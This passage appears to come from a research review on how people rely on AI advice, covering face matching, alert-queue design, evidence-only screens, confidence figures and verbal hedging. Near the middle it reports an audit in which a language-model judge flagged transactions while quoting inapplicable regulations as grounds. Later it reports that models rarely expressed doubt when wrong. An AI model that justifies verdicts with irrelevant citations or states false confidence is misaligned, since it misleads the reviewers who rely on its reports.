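Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, report three preregistered experiments, meaning they published their plans in advance. Online participants in Germany saw photographs of two faces and decided whether they showed the same man. The advice came from a real face-recognition model that was right on 92.5% of the pairs. Participants knew the model could be wrong but not how often, and received no feedback on their answers. The best 10% of participants earned a bonus.

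In the first experiment, 80 people each judged 160 pairs. For half of the pairs, the AI's answer was on the screen from the start. For the other half, they could press a key to see it, and they did so on 26.5% of those pairs. They followed the advice more often when they had asked for it, mainly when the advice was right.

Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the two designs. When the AI was right, the odds of a correct decision were 13% lower with advice on request (p = 0.049), because people who didn't ask missed correct advice. When the AI was wrong, people did somewhat better with advice on request, though the difference could be due to chance. When designers hold advice back, reviewers usually accept less wrong advice, but they also reject or miss more correct advice.

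Kokje and colleagues think participants asked for advice when they were unsure, which would also explain why they then followed it. This would be a problem in an alert queue. In the invented queue, the reviewer working alone closed three real cases that the system would have escalated. If those cases looked harmless, the reviewer would have had no reason to ask for advice and would have missed it where it was most useful.

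It is hard to predict how often reviewers would ask for advice. In *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025), 200 people each had four chances to request advice and took 81% of them. People who had less confidence in themselves or more confidence in the AI asked more often. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), people asked for advice much less often when money was at stake. In a follow-up study with 853 people, where advice appeared automatically, the money made people more accurate only if they had AI advice, apparently because they overrode it more often.

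In the second face-matching experiment, 77 participants always saw the AI's answer and could request only a similarity score. They requested it on 12.0% of pairs when the AI was right and 19.9% when it was wrong, so a request was a weak sign that the AI was wrong. Those who asked then followed the AI less, even when it was right. Kokje and colleagues infer that people ask for an answer when they are undecided and for a score when they doubt the answer given. The score could not have settled many doubts, because the AI answered "match" whenever the score was above 60%.

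### Advice only when the reviewer disagrees

In the third experiment, 86 people judged 40 pairs without advice, 40 with the AI's answer shown at once, and 40 in the disagreement design. In the disagreement design, they switched to the AI's answer 43.6% of the time when it contradicted theirs. Their final accuracy was 93.2%, slightly above the AI's 92.5% and not significantly different from the 92.3% they reached with the advice shown at once. Accuracy was higher in both designs than without advice.

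The published percentages translate into these errors per 1,000 decisions:

| | Shown at once | Shown on disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected a correct AI answer | 56 | 40 |
| Agreed with a wrong AI answer after seeing it | 21 | 9 |
| Agreed with a wrong AI answer without seeing it | – | 19 |
| All errors | 77 | 68 |

The disagreement design showed no advice when a participant and the AI made the same mistake, so nothing prompted a second look. Wrong agreement therefore came to 2.82% of all decisions (third row), compared with 2.12% when the advice was on the screen from the start.

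Kokje and colleagues also compare the two designs without the shared mistakes, which makes the disagreement design look better (0.90% compared with 2.12%). There is a case for leaving these mistakes out, because *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out that they don't show reliance. But doing so removes the mistakes that people would have made alone from only one side of the comparison, as with the altered mammograms. For an organisation that wants to know how many errors get through, 2.82% is the relevant figure.

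The gap can account for the higher total only if seeing the advice at once helps some people avoid mistakes they would otherwise have made. There is some sign of this. Participants' unaided first answers matched 25.6% of the AI's wrong answers. The rate was 28.3% when the advice was shown at once, so wrong advice seems to have raised it very little. In the disagreement design, the rate was 37.6% by the final decision. Perhaps some people who saw a wrong answer next to the faces looked harder and rejected it. However, the AI was wrong on only nine of the 120 pairs, so a few unusual faces could have produced the pattern.

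Kokje and colleagues conclude that holding advice back reduces overreliance but increases underreliance. The opposite happened over all the decisions in the third experiment, where participants rejected fewer correct answers and agreed with more wrong ones. In the disagreement design, participants did reject 41% of the correct advice they saw, but they saw it only for pairs they had already answered incorrectly.

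This selection also makes the AI look less accurate than it is. It was right on 92.5% of all pairs but on only 64% of those where it contradicted the participant, so participants had some reason to switch less than half the time. They switched to 59% of the AI's correct answers and 16% of its wrong ones, so they could often tell them apart.

In the invented queue of 1,000 alerts, the reviewer disagrees with the system on 103, and the system is right on 52 of them:

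| Message after the reviewer's first decision | Times shown | System right | Real cases among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The system recommends closing" | 51 | 49 | 2 |
| "The system recommends escalating" | 52 | 3 | 3 |

The reviewer caught both real cases in the top row without help but might now close them. The system also recommends closing two other real cases, but no message appears for those because the reviewer has already closed them. Messages to close can therefore prevent unnecessary escalations but can never help the reviewer catch a case they missed. Only the messages to escalate, in the bottom row, can do that, and 49 of those 52 are wrong. A team that worries mainly about missed cases could show only the messages to escalate, if its reviewers would still take them seriously.

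The experiments in *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation* (2018) found that people without feedback tend to judge an adviser by how often it agrees with them. Reviewers who see the system's recommendation only when it contradicts their decision could therefore come to distrust it, even if it matches their decision on nine alerts out of ten.

### Does the first answer become an anchor?

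Reviewers who have recorded a decision may stick to it because it is theirs. The veterinary radiologists who decided first kept about 95% of the diagnoses on which the AI disagreed with them. Kokje and colleagues found that participants were more confident when they rejected wrong advice than when they accepted correct advice. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports an exploratory analysis of 206 trials in which 27 people initially disagreed with the AI. The more confident people were in their first answer, the less likely they were to adopt the AI's (odds ratio 0.58), even after the researchers adjusted for whether each answer was correct. Earlier research summarised in *Right, No Matter Why* (2023) found that people with stronger opinions are less willing to accept an algorithm's advice.

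None of this proves anchoring, because a reviewer who updates reasonably will also keep an answer that rests on strong evidence. A link between first and final answers doesn't prove it either, because an expert who looks at the same image twice, as the pathologists in *Stuck on Suggestions* did, will tend to see the same thing even without an anchor.

A better test would compare people who record a first answer with people who spend the same time on the case but record nothing. Jessica, writing on a Columbia University statistics blog in 2022, suggested using simple interruptions as a similar baseline. Their effect shows how much people improve just by stopping to think, and more elaborate designs should have to do better than that. The decide-first and forced-wait conditions in the meal experiment come close to this comparison, and their results did not differ significantly. There is therefore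 no sign that recording an answer helped or created a strong anchor, though the experiment could have missed a modest effect.

The design of the second screen may also matter. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026), the question reappeared with the participant's first choice already filled in. Keeping that answer takes less work than changing it, so the effect of effort that Beck and colleagues found could favour the reviewer's first answer here.

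Changing an answer can also be embarrassing. In *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025), participants could revise an answer only when the AI disagreed with it. Those in the treatment group, designed to make them worry about how they looked to others, followed the AI 4.5 percentage points less often, and their performance fell from 80.9% to 78.2%. They knew the AI was 85% accurate, yet they apparently rejected its advice and kept answers that were right only about a quarter of the time. A decide-first interface that lets a manager see every change of mind could have the same effect.

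Anchoring on an initial decision helps reviewers who have correctly escalated an alert resist the system's recommendation to close it, but it is harmful when a reviewer has closed a real case and then ignores a correct recommendation to escalate it.

### Token first answers

If the interface reveals the advice after any answer, a hurried reviewer can press either button to see it and only then start thinking. The reviewer is then still deciding after seeing the recommendation, and the team can't rely on the recorded first answers as a measure of unaided judgment.

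Experiments provide little evidence of how often professionals would give a token first answer, because researchers take steps to prevent it. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024), for example, participants competed for a bonus on their first answer as well as their final one. First answers in the disagreement design for face matching were right about 88% of the time, so they were clearly not tokens, but few alert teams reward the accuracy of a decision that the reviewer can change a moment later.

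People often answer quickly because the case is easy, so a quick first answer isn't proof that someone is cheating. In the experiment on image concerns, each extra ten seconds spent on a first answer went with a 2.2-point drop in accuracy, even after adjusting for how hard the image was. A more informative check would be to compare the accuracy of reviewers' first answers with their accuracy on similar alerts where no advice will follow. If the first answers are much less accurate, the reviewers are probably not trying.

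The disagreement design allows a worse version of this shortcut. When there are only two options, the absence of a message reveals the recommendation as clearly as a message does. A reviewer of the invented queue could press "close" on every alert and stop to think only when a disagreement message appeared, which would happen 114 times. The other 886 alerts would close without anyone examining them, including the four real cases the system had missed.

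## Can the system supply evidence without a verdict?

An evidence-only interface fetches the records for an alert but makes no recommendation, so the reviewer has to work out what they mean. Decide-first, delayed and on-request designs keep the recommendation and only change when reviewers see it.

### Two kinds of help with one login

Suppose a security tool flags a 2 a.m. login to the account of an accountant in Leeds. The system could show the analyst either of these columns:

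| Explanation of the system's verdict | Evidence about the login |
|---|---|
| Recommendation: escalate (risk score 87) | The login came from Lisbon, and all her earlier ones came from the UK |
| New country: +41 | The travel system has her on a flight that landed in Lisbon five hours earlier |
| New device: +28 | The laptop is not one that the company issued |
| Unusual hour: +18 | Someone approved the login on her phone |
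| | Four minutes later, the account began forwarding invoices to an outside address |

The left column explains how the model reached 87. That explanation can be accurate even if the login is harmless, and it leaves out the flight and the forwarding because the model didn't use them. An analyst who knows about the trip can still see that the new country accounts for nearly half of the score, and discount it. However, the fraud analysts at the online retailer did no better with real explanations of this kind than with fake ones.

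The right column is about the login. The flight and the phone approval suggest an accountant on a work trip, while the unknown laptop and the forwarding suggest a thief with her password. The analyst still has to weigh the two explanations.

### Evidence for and against each possibility

In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, Miller (2023) proposed building decision support around evidence of the second kind. In the usual design, which he calls "recommend and defend", the system gives an answer and then justifies it. He proposed that the system instead present evidence for and against each hypothesis and leave the choice to the person. For the login, the screen would list what supports and contradicts "she is travelling", and do the same for "someone stole her password".

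Miller concedes that recommendations may still work best for some purposes, such as making decisions at scale, which describes much of alert review. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) adds that Miller's design demands more mental effort and suits decisions where people have time to explore the options. It may therefore fit a Tier 2 investigation better than the first pass through a thousand alerts.

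Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, built a version that gives each item of evidence a weight. In the standard definition, the weight is the logarithm of a ratio:

weight = log₁₀ [chance of seeing the item if the hypothesis is true / chance of seeing it if the hypothesis is false].

Suppose mail forwarding starts after 20% of hijacked logins and 0.5% of genuine ones. The ratio is 40, and its base-10 logarithm gives forwarding a weight of +1.60 in favour of a hijacking. If 10% of hijacked logins and 95% of genuine ones have a phone approval, the approval has a weight of −0.98, which favours a genuine login. Le and colleagues found in experiments that people decided more accurately and relied less on the AI when it showed weights of evidence than when it gave recommendations, though underreliance rose slightly.

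### The word-puzzle experiment

Miller later tested the idea again with Benk, in the word-puzzle experiment where people who saw recommendations had a lower criterion. Each puzzle had 16 words, some chosen to mislead people about whether the theme was present. Participants did ten puzzles with feedback and then ten without. The AI's answers came from GPT-4, and the researchers set its accuracy at 70%.

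The 290 participants, all lay people in the UK, each used one of five interfaces. One had no AI. The table shows how far the criterion in the other four differed from that group's:

| Interface | Difference in criterion | p |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation only | −0.19 | 0.002 |
| Recommendation with an explanation and uncertainty cues | −0.34 | < 0.001 |
| Recommendation with tools for exploring other interpretations | −0.21 | < 0.001 |
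| Evidence and uncertainty, no recommendation | −0.09 | 0.137 |

Accuracy did not differ significantly between the five groups. Benk and Miller conclude that recommendations introduce a "hidden bias" into people's judgement, whereas people who see only evidence apply the same standard they would without AI.

The second half of that conclusion has weaker support than the first. Each difference in the table has a standard error of 0.06, so the 95% confidence interval for the evidence-only group runs from about −0.21 to +0.03. That interval includes zero, but it also includes −0.19, the recommendation group's shift. Comparing the two groups directly would be more useful, but the paper reports no such test. If the groups were of similar size, the gap of 0.10 between them would have a p-value of about 0.1. The evidence-only group differs clearly from the group that saw a recommendation with an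 explanation.

A lower criterion isn't necessarily a bias, either. The baseline criterion in the paper is 1.16, which is very cautious. For a reviewer that cautious, with a d' of 2 and the invented queue, lowering the criterion by 0.19 would help wherever a missed case is more than about six times as bad as a wasted escalation. It would do harm where a false accusation is the worse mistake, as in the forensic investigation that Benk and Miller use as their example. In a queue where nearly nine in ten recommendations are to close, the criterion might well rise instead.

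Benk and Miller also claim that experts are just as susceptible as novices. Their evidence is that participants who knew more about such puzzles had a higher d' but did not differ in criterion. To support the claim, they would instead have to show that the recommendation shifted the criterion equally in both groups. The participants they call experts were also lay people who were good at puzzles.

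Participants took much longer with the evidence-only design, averaging 48.5 seconds per puzzle compared with 28.9 seconds with the recommendation alone. At those speeds, 1,000 alerts would take 13.5 hours instead of eight, with no measurable gain in accuracy. However, d' improved most between the two sets of puzzles in the evidence-only group, so the design may have a benefit that a short experiment can't capture. If reviewers learn more by working through evidence themselves, the extra time could be worthwhile over months, but ten puzzles per set are too few to tell.

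### Search results against verdicts

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind compared the two kinds of help on a more realistic task. They asked online workers to check the factual accuracy of sentences written by Google's Gemini model. A second AI could help them. It split the sentence into claims, searched the web, picked out quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. Because it worked in separate steps, the researchers could show some of its output and hide the rest.

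They first sorted the sentences by how consistently the AI reached the same verdict when they ran it up to 50 times. The AI was more accurate than the workers overall, but on the 280 sentences where it was least consistent, it was right only 60.5% of the time. The workers did better than that without help, so these were the sentences worth giving to people. Ten separate groups, averaging 72 workers, then judged them with different parts of the AI's output. Three of the groups show the pattern:

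| Shown to workers | Correct, all 280 sentences | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotations | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same, with reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |

(The paper gives the last figure only in a chart. The 45% follows from the other numbers in its row.)

The workers who saw everything were the most accurate when the AI was right, but did far worse than unaided workers when it was wrong. The workers who saw only search results and quotations gained eight points of accuracy when the AI was right and lost none when it was wrong. No other design achieved both. Search results without the quotations made no difference, so the benefit seems to have come from the AI's selection of relevant passages.

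The researchers also showed some workers two complete arguments, one that the sentence was accurate and one that it was inaccurate. This resembles Miller's evidence for and against, except that each argument included a verdict. Workers who saw both sides got 64.9% right, slightly fewer than those who saw nothing, though the difference could be chance. Jain and colleagues point out that they had not trained the AI to argue both sides, and that the workers had twice as much text to read as in any other design. The workers may have ignored the text.

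A later study had more success with competing answers. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) took questions where a model's confidence was low and showed people its two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. Accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the model's own 37.7%. People gained 17.4 points on questions the model got right, which accounts for about two-thirds of the improvement. On questions it got wrong, they gained 5.3 points, which was not significant. An alert has only two possible answers, so showing the case for both is easy. Xu and colleagues did not test evidence without candidate answers.

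The advantage of evidence in the DeepMind study is less certain than the table suggests. The gain over no help (p = 0.023) would not be significant after a standard correction for comparing nine designs with the same baseline. The overall difference between evidence and the full output was not significant either. The harm from the full output when the AI was wrong is much better established (p < 0.001), and it persisted when the researchers offered workers a bonus of an hour's pay for being right at least 80% of the time.

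The gain also disappeared with practice. In a later round, unaided workers from the same pool had improved from 67.3% to 74.1% on these sentences, and showing workers search results and quotations no longer helped. The full output with a confidence rating now lowered overall accuracy, to 70.0% (p = 0.004). Professional alert reviewers are probably more like the practised workers. For such reviewers, the study supports removing verdicts more strongly than it supports expecting much help from evidence.

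These results come from cases where the AI was not much better than a coin toss. If the rates in the table held for an AI that was right more than about 74% of the time, workers who saw its full output would make fewer mistakes overall than those who saw only evidence. Jain and colleagues found that other designs beat evidence alone on sentences where the AI was more confident. A fraud team might therefore use evidence-only screens for the middling scores it already sends to people, where the system's verdict is least useful. It should expect those reviews to take longer, because every form of help in the study slowed the workers down, and evidence was among the slowest.

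### Can explanations do the same job?

*Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) reviewed 35 experiments with 19,774 participants and found that explanations often made people more willing to accept a system, but in most cases did not make decisions more accurate or reduce automation bias. The review therefore offers little support for keeping the recommendation and adding an explanation, which many teams prefer to do in the hope that reviewers will notice bad reasoning.

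The experiments suggest that some people took an explanation as a sign that the system was trustworthy, whatever it said. Complicated explanations added to people's mental load and left them less able to check the advice, while very simple ones were especially misleading when the advice was wrong. Offering several types of explanation didn't help people spot wrong recommendations.

Romeo and Conti describe one contrary result, from an experiment in which 731 people solved mazes with an AI's help. Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) found that explanations can reduce overreliance if they are easy to use and the task is hard. They argue that people weigh the effort of checking against what they gain by it. A reviewer can check a quotation by following its link, but a paragraph of fluent reasoning mostly encourages them to agree. The DeepMind results fit this account quite well. When the AI's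 overall verdict was wrong, workers who saw it together with the evidence and reasoning did significantly worse than unaided workers, while those who saw the verdict alone did not.

Results for heatmaps conflict. In the mammography experiment by Pesapane and colleagues, adding heatmaps roughly halved the rate at which radiologists followed wrong advice, although the heatmap phase always came last. Romeo and Conti describe an experiment with 92 radiologists in which heatmaps helped only when the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, the heatmaps encouraged overdiagnosis, probably because the radiologists focused on the highlighted areas and neglected the rest of the image. A heatmap supplies some evidence by directing readers to tissue they can examine, but it also conveys a partial verdict by marking that tissue as suspicious.

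### How evidence can give away the verdict

Evidence can still favor one verdict when the recommendation is hidden. Suppose the system has already scored the Lisbon login at 87 when it assembles the evidence. If it selects only the records that raised the score, the analyst sees the foreign address and the unknown laptop but not the flight. If it lists the flight at the bottom of a long list, a hurried analyst may escalate before reaching it. Printing "Lisbon" in red can also push the analyst toward escalating. In each case, the analyst can easily tell what the system would have recommended, even though every item on the screen is true.

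Numerical weights reveal the system's recommendation even more directly. An analyst who sees +1.60 for the forwarding and −0.98 for the phone approval can add them to get +0.62, so the two items together are about four times as likely if the login was hijacked as if it was not. If the system uses the same sum to make its recommendation, the analyst has worked out the recommendation.

The DeepMind evidence had a similar problem. For each sentence, the researchers displayed the output of a run that had reached the AI's majority verdict, so even workers who saw no verdict read quotations that this run had selected. The quotations could have misled them when the verdict was wrong, but they still did slightly better than unaided workers. The full list of search results below the quotations and the links to the original pages may have protected them. The gain was smaller when the AI was wrong (2.5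 points instead of eight), perhaps because the selection was slanted or just because these sentences were harder to research.

*Who Makes the Decision?* (Chaughule, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed study of such leakage, though its reviewer is a language model, not a person. It audits an automated pipeline for spotting illicit Bitcoin transactions. One model gives each transaction a risk score, an AI "investigator" looks up related transactions and wallets, another component retrieves the relevant regulations, and a language model acts as judge. When the researchers varied the score but kept the evidence identical, one judge, Llama 3.1 8B, flagged nothing at a score of 0.3 or below and everything at 0.7 or above.

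Hiding the score from the judge did not solve the problem. Llama then flagged every transaction. Another judge, Qwen2.5 14B, flagged 72% of harmless transactions with high scores and 37% of those with low scores, although it could not see the scores. Chaughule and colleagues attribute this to the investigator, which had seen the scores while gathering the evidence. They tested whether the form of the evidence revealed the score, using features such as the number of wallet lookups, the number of tool errors and whether the investigator had run out of steps. Given a random pair of transactions, one with a high score and one with a low score, a statistical model using only these features identified the high-score one 80% of the time. With the labels shuffled, it was right 49% of the time, about the same as guessing.

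This shows that the evidence contained information about the score. The investigator may have searched differently because it was given a high score, or high-scoring transactions may have more complicated histories, which would lead to more lookups even without the score. Having it investigate the same transactions twice, with and without the score, would distinguish these explanations.

Nobody knows whether human reviewers pick up on such traces. Even an analyst who doesn't count lookups could easily infer from a two-page investigation that something is wrong, or from a three-line one that nothing is. Experience with a tool would make these cues easier to learn.

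A team can reduce the risk by gathering evidence before the system calculates a score, or by gathering it with a component that never receives the score. For each type of alert, the system can run the same searches, show the results in the same order and include the searches that found nothing. But a fixed list of searches will sometimes miss the one record that matters in an unusual case. Holmberg, Riveiro and Ziemke (2025) point out in *How do Levels of Automation in AI-Assisted Decision-Making Influence Cognitive Engagement?* that in Miller's design the person usually plays no part in producing the evidence. Letting analysts run their own further searches would help with both problems.

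An accurate quotation can still be irrelevant. When Chaughule and colleagues replaced the applicable regulations with ones that did not apply, Llama 3.1 8B still flagged transactions. In 50 of 123 flags, it quoted an inapplicable clause word for word as the basis. All of these quotations passed the pipeline's automatic check, which only confirmed that the text existed. A reviewer who sees a genuine log entry or screenshot still has to judge whether it is relevant to the alert.

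The audit's test for leakage would also work in an alert queue, as long as the team applies it to the form of the evidence and not its content. Good evidence about a hijacked account should predict an accurate system's recommendation, because both reflect what happened. But if the number of items, their order or the length of the summary predicts the recommendation among alerts with similar facts, reviewers could be following a verdict the team thought it had hidden.

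## Does telling reviewers how uncertain the system is reduce wrong agreement?

A team that keeps the recommendation on the screen can attach a statement of doubt to it, in the hope that reviewers will check the doubtful ones. Suppose fraud software has held a card payment and now recommends closing the alert. The screen could add any of these messages:

| Type of message | Example next to "close" | Differs between alerts? |
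|---|---|---|
| Numerical confidence | "95% likely to be harmless" | Yes |
| Verbal hedge | "I'm not sure, but this looks harmless" | Only if the system hedges selectively |
| Missing evidence | "The card's earlier purchases did not load" | Yes |
| General warning | "This system makes mistakes" | No |

A general warning can make reviewers more careful, but only the other three can show them where to look, and only if they appear where the system is wrong.

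### What a calibrated 95% leaves out

A confidence figure is *calibrated* if it matches how often the system is right, so that 95% of the recommendations marked "95%" are correct. In the invented queue of 1,000 alerts, the system recommends closing 886 and is wrong on four of them. Suppose it shows two levels of confidence:

| Confidence shown with "close" | Alerts | Real cases among them |
|---|---|---|
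| 95% | 40 | 2 |
| 99.8% | 846 | 2 |

Both figures are calibrated. They are also useful, because a reviewer who investigates the 40 less certain alerts finds one real case for every 20 opened, compared with about one for every 220 when checking "close" recommendations at random.

But all 40 alerts carry the same number, so only the evidence can help the reviewer tell the two real cases from the 38 false alarms. The other two real cases are among the 846 alerts marked 99.8%, where a reviewer would have to open 423 alerts on average to find each one. These two errors are consistent with the 99.8% figure, since a system that is right that often will make about two mistakes in 846 alerts.

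The system could show 99.5% confidence with every "close" recommendation and be calibrated if 99.5% of those recommendations were correct, but the number wouldn't help reviewers choose which alerts to check.

Researchers therefore measure two properties. *Expected calibration error* is the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy across bands of cases with similar confidence, weighted by the number of cases in each band. The *area under the curve* (AUC) is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The two-level display has almost no calibration error and an AUC of 0.73. Showing 99.5% every time would also give almost no calibration error, but an AUC of 0.5.

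### Confidence as a number

People respond to confidence figures. In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, 2020), 72 online workers predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year from eight facts, such as age and occupation. After 20 practice cases with feedback, they judged 40 more, answering each one alone before choosing between their own answer and the AI's. Half of the workers saw a calibrated confidence figure, stated as how many times out of 10 the AI was correct on similar people.

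Workers who saw the AI's confidence figure chose its answer more often overall (p = 0.035). Nearly all of the increase came from cases where confidence was above 80%. At lower confidence the figure made little difference, though workers may have trusted the AI slightly less when confidence was below 60%.

The workers' final accuracy did not change, although they had learned when to doubt the AI. They mostly agreed already with its high-confidence answers. The cases where it had low confidence were usually hard for them too, and their own answers were no better than the AI's.

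Zhang and colleagues split these results by confidence, not by whether the AI was right, so the results don't directly show how people responded to wrong advice. The cases were drawn equally from five confidence bands between 50% and 100%. In 40 such cases, a calibrated AI would make about ten mistakes, fewer than two of them above 80% confidence, so extra trust at high confidence could do little harm in this study.

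Showing the system's confidence could do more harm in an alert queue, where nearly every "close" recommendation has high confidence. Suppose a reviewer of the invented queue investigates the 40 doubtful alerts and finds both real cases, but stops reading the 846 confident ones and misses the two there. That reviewer catches two of the four cases that the system wanted to close, the same number that the invented reviewer caught with no advice. The confidence figure would have saved a lot of work without helping the reviewer catch more of the system's mistakes.

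More recent experiments have tested uncertainty only in combination with other help. In the DeepMind fact-checking study (2025), the AI's full output, which included a confidence rating, lowered practised workers' accuracy. In Benk and Miller's word puzzles (2026), people's criterion shifted most when the recommendation came with an explanation and uncertainty cues. Either result could be due to the explanations, so neither shows that a confidence number alone would do harm. But they give a team no reason to expect that adding one will prevent wrong agreement.

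### Matching the number to the cost of a mistake

"95% likely to be harmless" sounds like a good reason to close an alert. But if a missed case is 19 times as costly as a wasted escalation, the team should escalate anything with more than a 5% chance of being real, and this alert is exactly on the line. Chowdhury and Tanvir (2026), in *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage*, propose building this comparison into the screen. Their cut-off is

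threshold = cost of a wasted escalation / (cost of a wasted escalation + cost of a missed attack).

If a missed attack is ten times as bad as a wasted escalation, the threshold for escalating is 1/11, or 9.1%. An alert with a 10% chance of being an attack should therefore go to an investigator, even though closing such alerts would be right nine times out of ten. The proposed screen shows a calibrated probability, a label for high, medium or low uncertainty, and a recommendation based on the threshold.

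Chowdhury and Tanvir tested the idea only in simulation. They took records from UNSW-NB15, a public collection of network traffic, and treated each one as an alert. No analysts took part. A fixed rule stood in for the analyst under each design, and the researchers ran it with two standard models, logistic regression and a random forest:

| Simulated screen | Rule standing in for the analyst | Missed attacks (regression / forest) | False alarms escalated (regression / forest) |
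|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | Escalate at 50% or more | 23,693 / 27,400 | 12,959 / 12,034 |
| Uncalibrated confidence | Escalate at 70% or more | 32,490 / 27,509 | 9,285 / 7,681 |
| Proposed design | Escalate at 9.1% or more, after calibration | 2,286 / 77 | 20,396 / 18,007 |

With the costs set at 10 and 1, the proposed design reduced the total cost by 83% for the regression and 93% for the forest, compared with showing only the prediction. Almost any model would miss fewer attacks if the cut-off dropped from 50% to 9.1%, and software could apply the lower cut-off without showing anyone a number. The simulation is a good argument for setting cut-offs by cost. It doesn't show that analysts would follow the new screen, or that uncalibrated confidence leads real analysts to wait for 70%.

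The researchers have not yet run the human study. They plan to recruit 25 graduate-level students and 15 practitioners, and mainly to compare the proposed screen with the one that shows only a prediction. The proposed screen adds a confidence figure, an uncertainty label and a recommendation, so even a clear result wouldn't show which of the three had helped.

The uncertainty label also needs fixing before anyone tests it. An alert counts as highly uncertain if its probability is between 45% and 55%, and as having low uncertainty if it is below 35% or above 65%. When the threshold is 9.1%, the closest decisions are on alerts with probabilities around 9%, and the screen would label all of these "low uncertainty". An analyst could easily take that to mean they can be closed. The safety rule that escalates every highly uncertain alert also changes nothing at this threshold, because those alerts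 are already far above it. Centring the labels on the threshold would solve both problems.

Calibration also depends on how common real attacks are. If half of the alerts in the training data are attacks, an alert whose evidence fits an attack and a false alarm equally well will get a probability of 50%. In the invented queue, where 2% of alerts are real, the same evidence means a 2% chance. A team therefore has to calibrate the system on its own alerts, and it needs many of them to check high confidence levels. Among 846 alerts marked 99.8%, either zero or four mistakes would be unsurprising, so the team can learn little from one such batch about whether the figure is correct.

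### Doubt in words

Language models can express doubt in a sentence instead of a number. In *I'm Not Sure, But…* (2024), Kim, Liao and colleagues asked 404 online workers eight yes-or-no medical questions. Most workers also saw answers that the researchers had adapted from Microsoft's Copilot and presented as coming from a fictional search engine. Four answers were right and four were wrong. In two groups, half of the answers began with a hedge, which was in the first person for one group ("I'm not sure, but…") and impersonal for the other ("It's not clear, but…").

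Because half of the AI's answers were right and each question had only two options, the published averages allow a rough estimate of how people treated right and wrong answers:

| | Agreed with the AI | Correct | Accepted right answers (estimate) | Accepted wrong answers (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% | 95% | 67% |
| Impersonal hedges | 77.6% | 67.9% | 96% | 60% |
| First-person hedges | 74.8% | 72.8% | 98% | 52% |
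| No AI (would have matched anyway) | 58.4% | 74.2% | 83% | 34% |

(The estimate for right answers is agreement plus accuracy minus 50 points, and the estimate for wrong answers is agreement minus accuracy plus 50 points. Both are approximate because the averages come from a statistical model.)

First-person hedges seem to have cut acceptance of wrong answers by about 15 percentage points while barely changing acceptance of right ones. In an exploratory analysis, Kim and colleagues similarly attribute the higher accuracy to less overreliance. Impersonal hedges had a weaker effect that could be due to chance. Even with first-person hedges, people accepted wrong answers far more often than they would have reached those answers on their own.

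The result is surprising because the researchers added the hedges at random, so a hedged answer was no more likely to be wrong than any other. The hedges probably worked by making people check the answers. In the first-person group, participants said they had searched the internet for 34% of the hedged answers and 23% of the others.

But the group that saw hedges on some answers was almost as accurate on answers without a hedge (73.6%) as on those with one (75.7%). Both figures are well above the 63.9% accuracy of people who never saw a hedge. Seeing a few hedges apparently made people more careful with every answer, much as a general warning might. Eight questions are too few to show whether this effect would last, and reviewers who saw random hedges every day could learn to ignore them.

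The conditions also favoured checking, because participants could use any source they liked and spent about two minutes on each question. They were less willing to use the system that hedged in the first person, rating their intention to use it at 2.91 out of 5, compared with 3.25 for the system that never hedged.

A hedge would be more useful if it appeared when the model was more likely to be wrong. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in January 2025) examined how much of a model's internal confidence reaches the reader. In a UC Irvine news item (2025), Steyvers calls the difference between people's confidence in the answers and the models' own confidence a "calibration gap". The "discrimination gap" is the difference in how well people and models can tell right answers from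 wrong ones.

The 301 participants read answers and explanations from three language models and estimated the chance that each answer was right. The models' internal probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, with an AUC of 0.75 to 0.78. The estimates of participants who read the models' ordinary explanations had an AUC of only 0.59 to 0.60. In a second experiment, longer explanations made people more confident without making them better at spotting errors.

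The second experiment also varied the wording of the answers. Answers that began "I am not sure" lowered people's estimates, and those that began "I am sure" raised them. The researchers then simulated a model whose wording reflects its confidence by keeping only the responses in which the two matched. This narrowed both gaps considerably.

Matching the wording to the model's confidence improved participants' judgements about the AI, but it did not make their own answers to the multiple-choice questions more accurate. Across all the multiple-choice experiments, they chose the AI's answer 82% of the time. When they chose another, they were right in 33% of cases, while the AI's answer would have been right in 39%. Like the workers who predicted incomes, they usually lacked the knowledge to do better.

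A model may not hedge in the right places. *Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) found that the language models of the time rarely expressed doubt, even when they were wrong. When the models were asked to state their confidence, on average 47% of their confident answers were wrong. That figure may not apply to newer models, but a team can measure the equivalent for its own system before reviewers see the wording. Microsoft suggests first-person hedges to designers as one way to reduce overreliance, but warns that such measures can backfire and need testing with the system's users.

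### A general warning

The simplest approach is to warn reviewers once, before they start work. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) reports three experiments in which participants played clinicians and classified images of invented tissue samples by whether most of the cells were dark or light. For the first 60 samples, a simulated AI's recommendation appeared above the image. It was right for 50 samples and wrong for the other ten, which all had the same 60–40 split of colours. Participants then classified 25 more samples without the AI.

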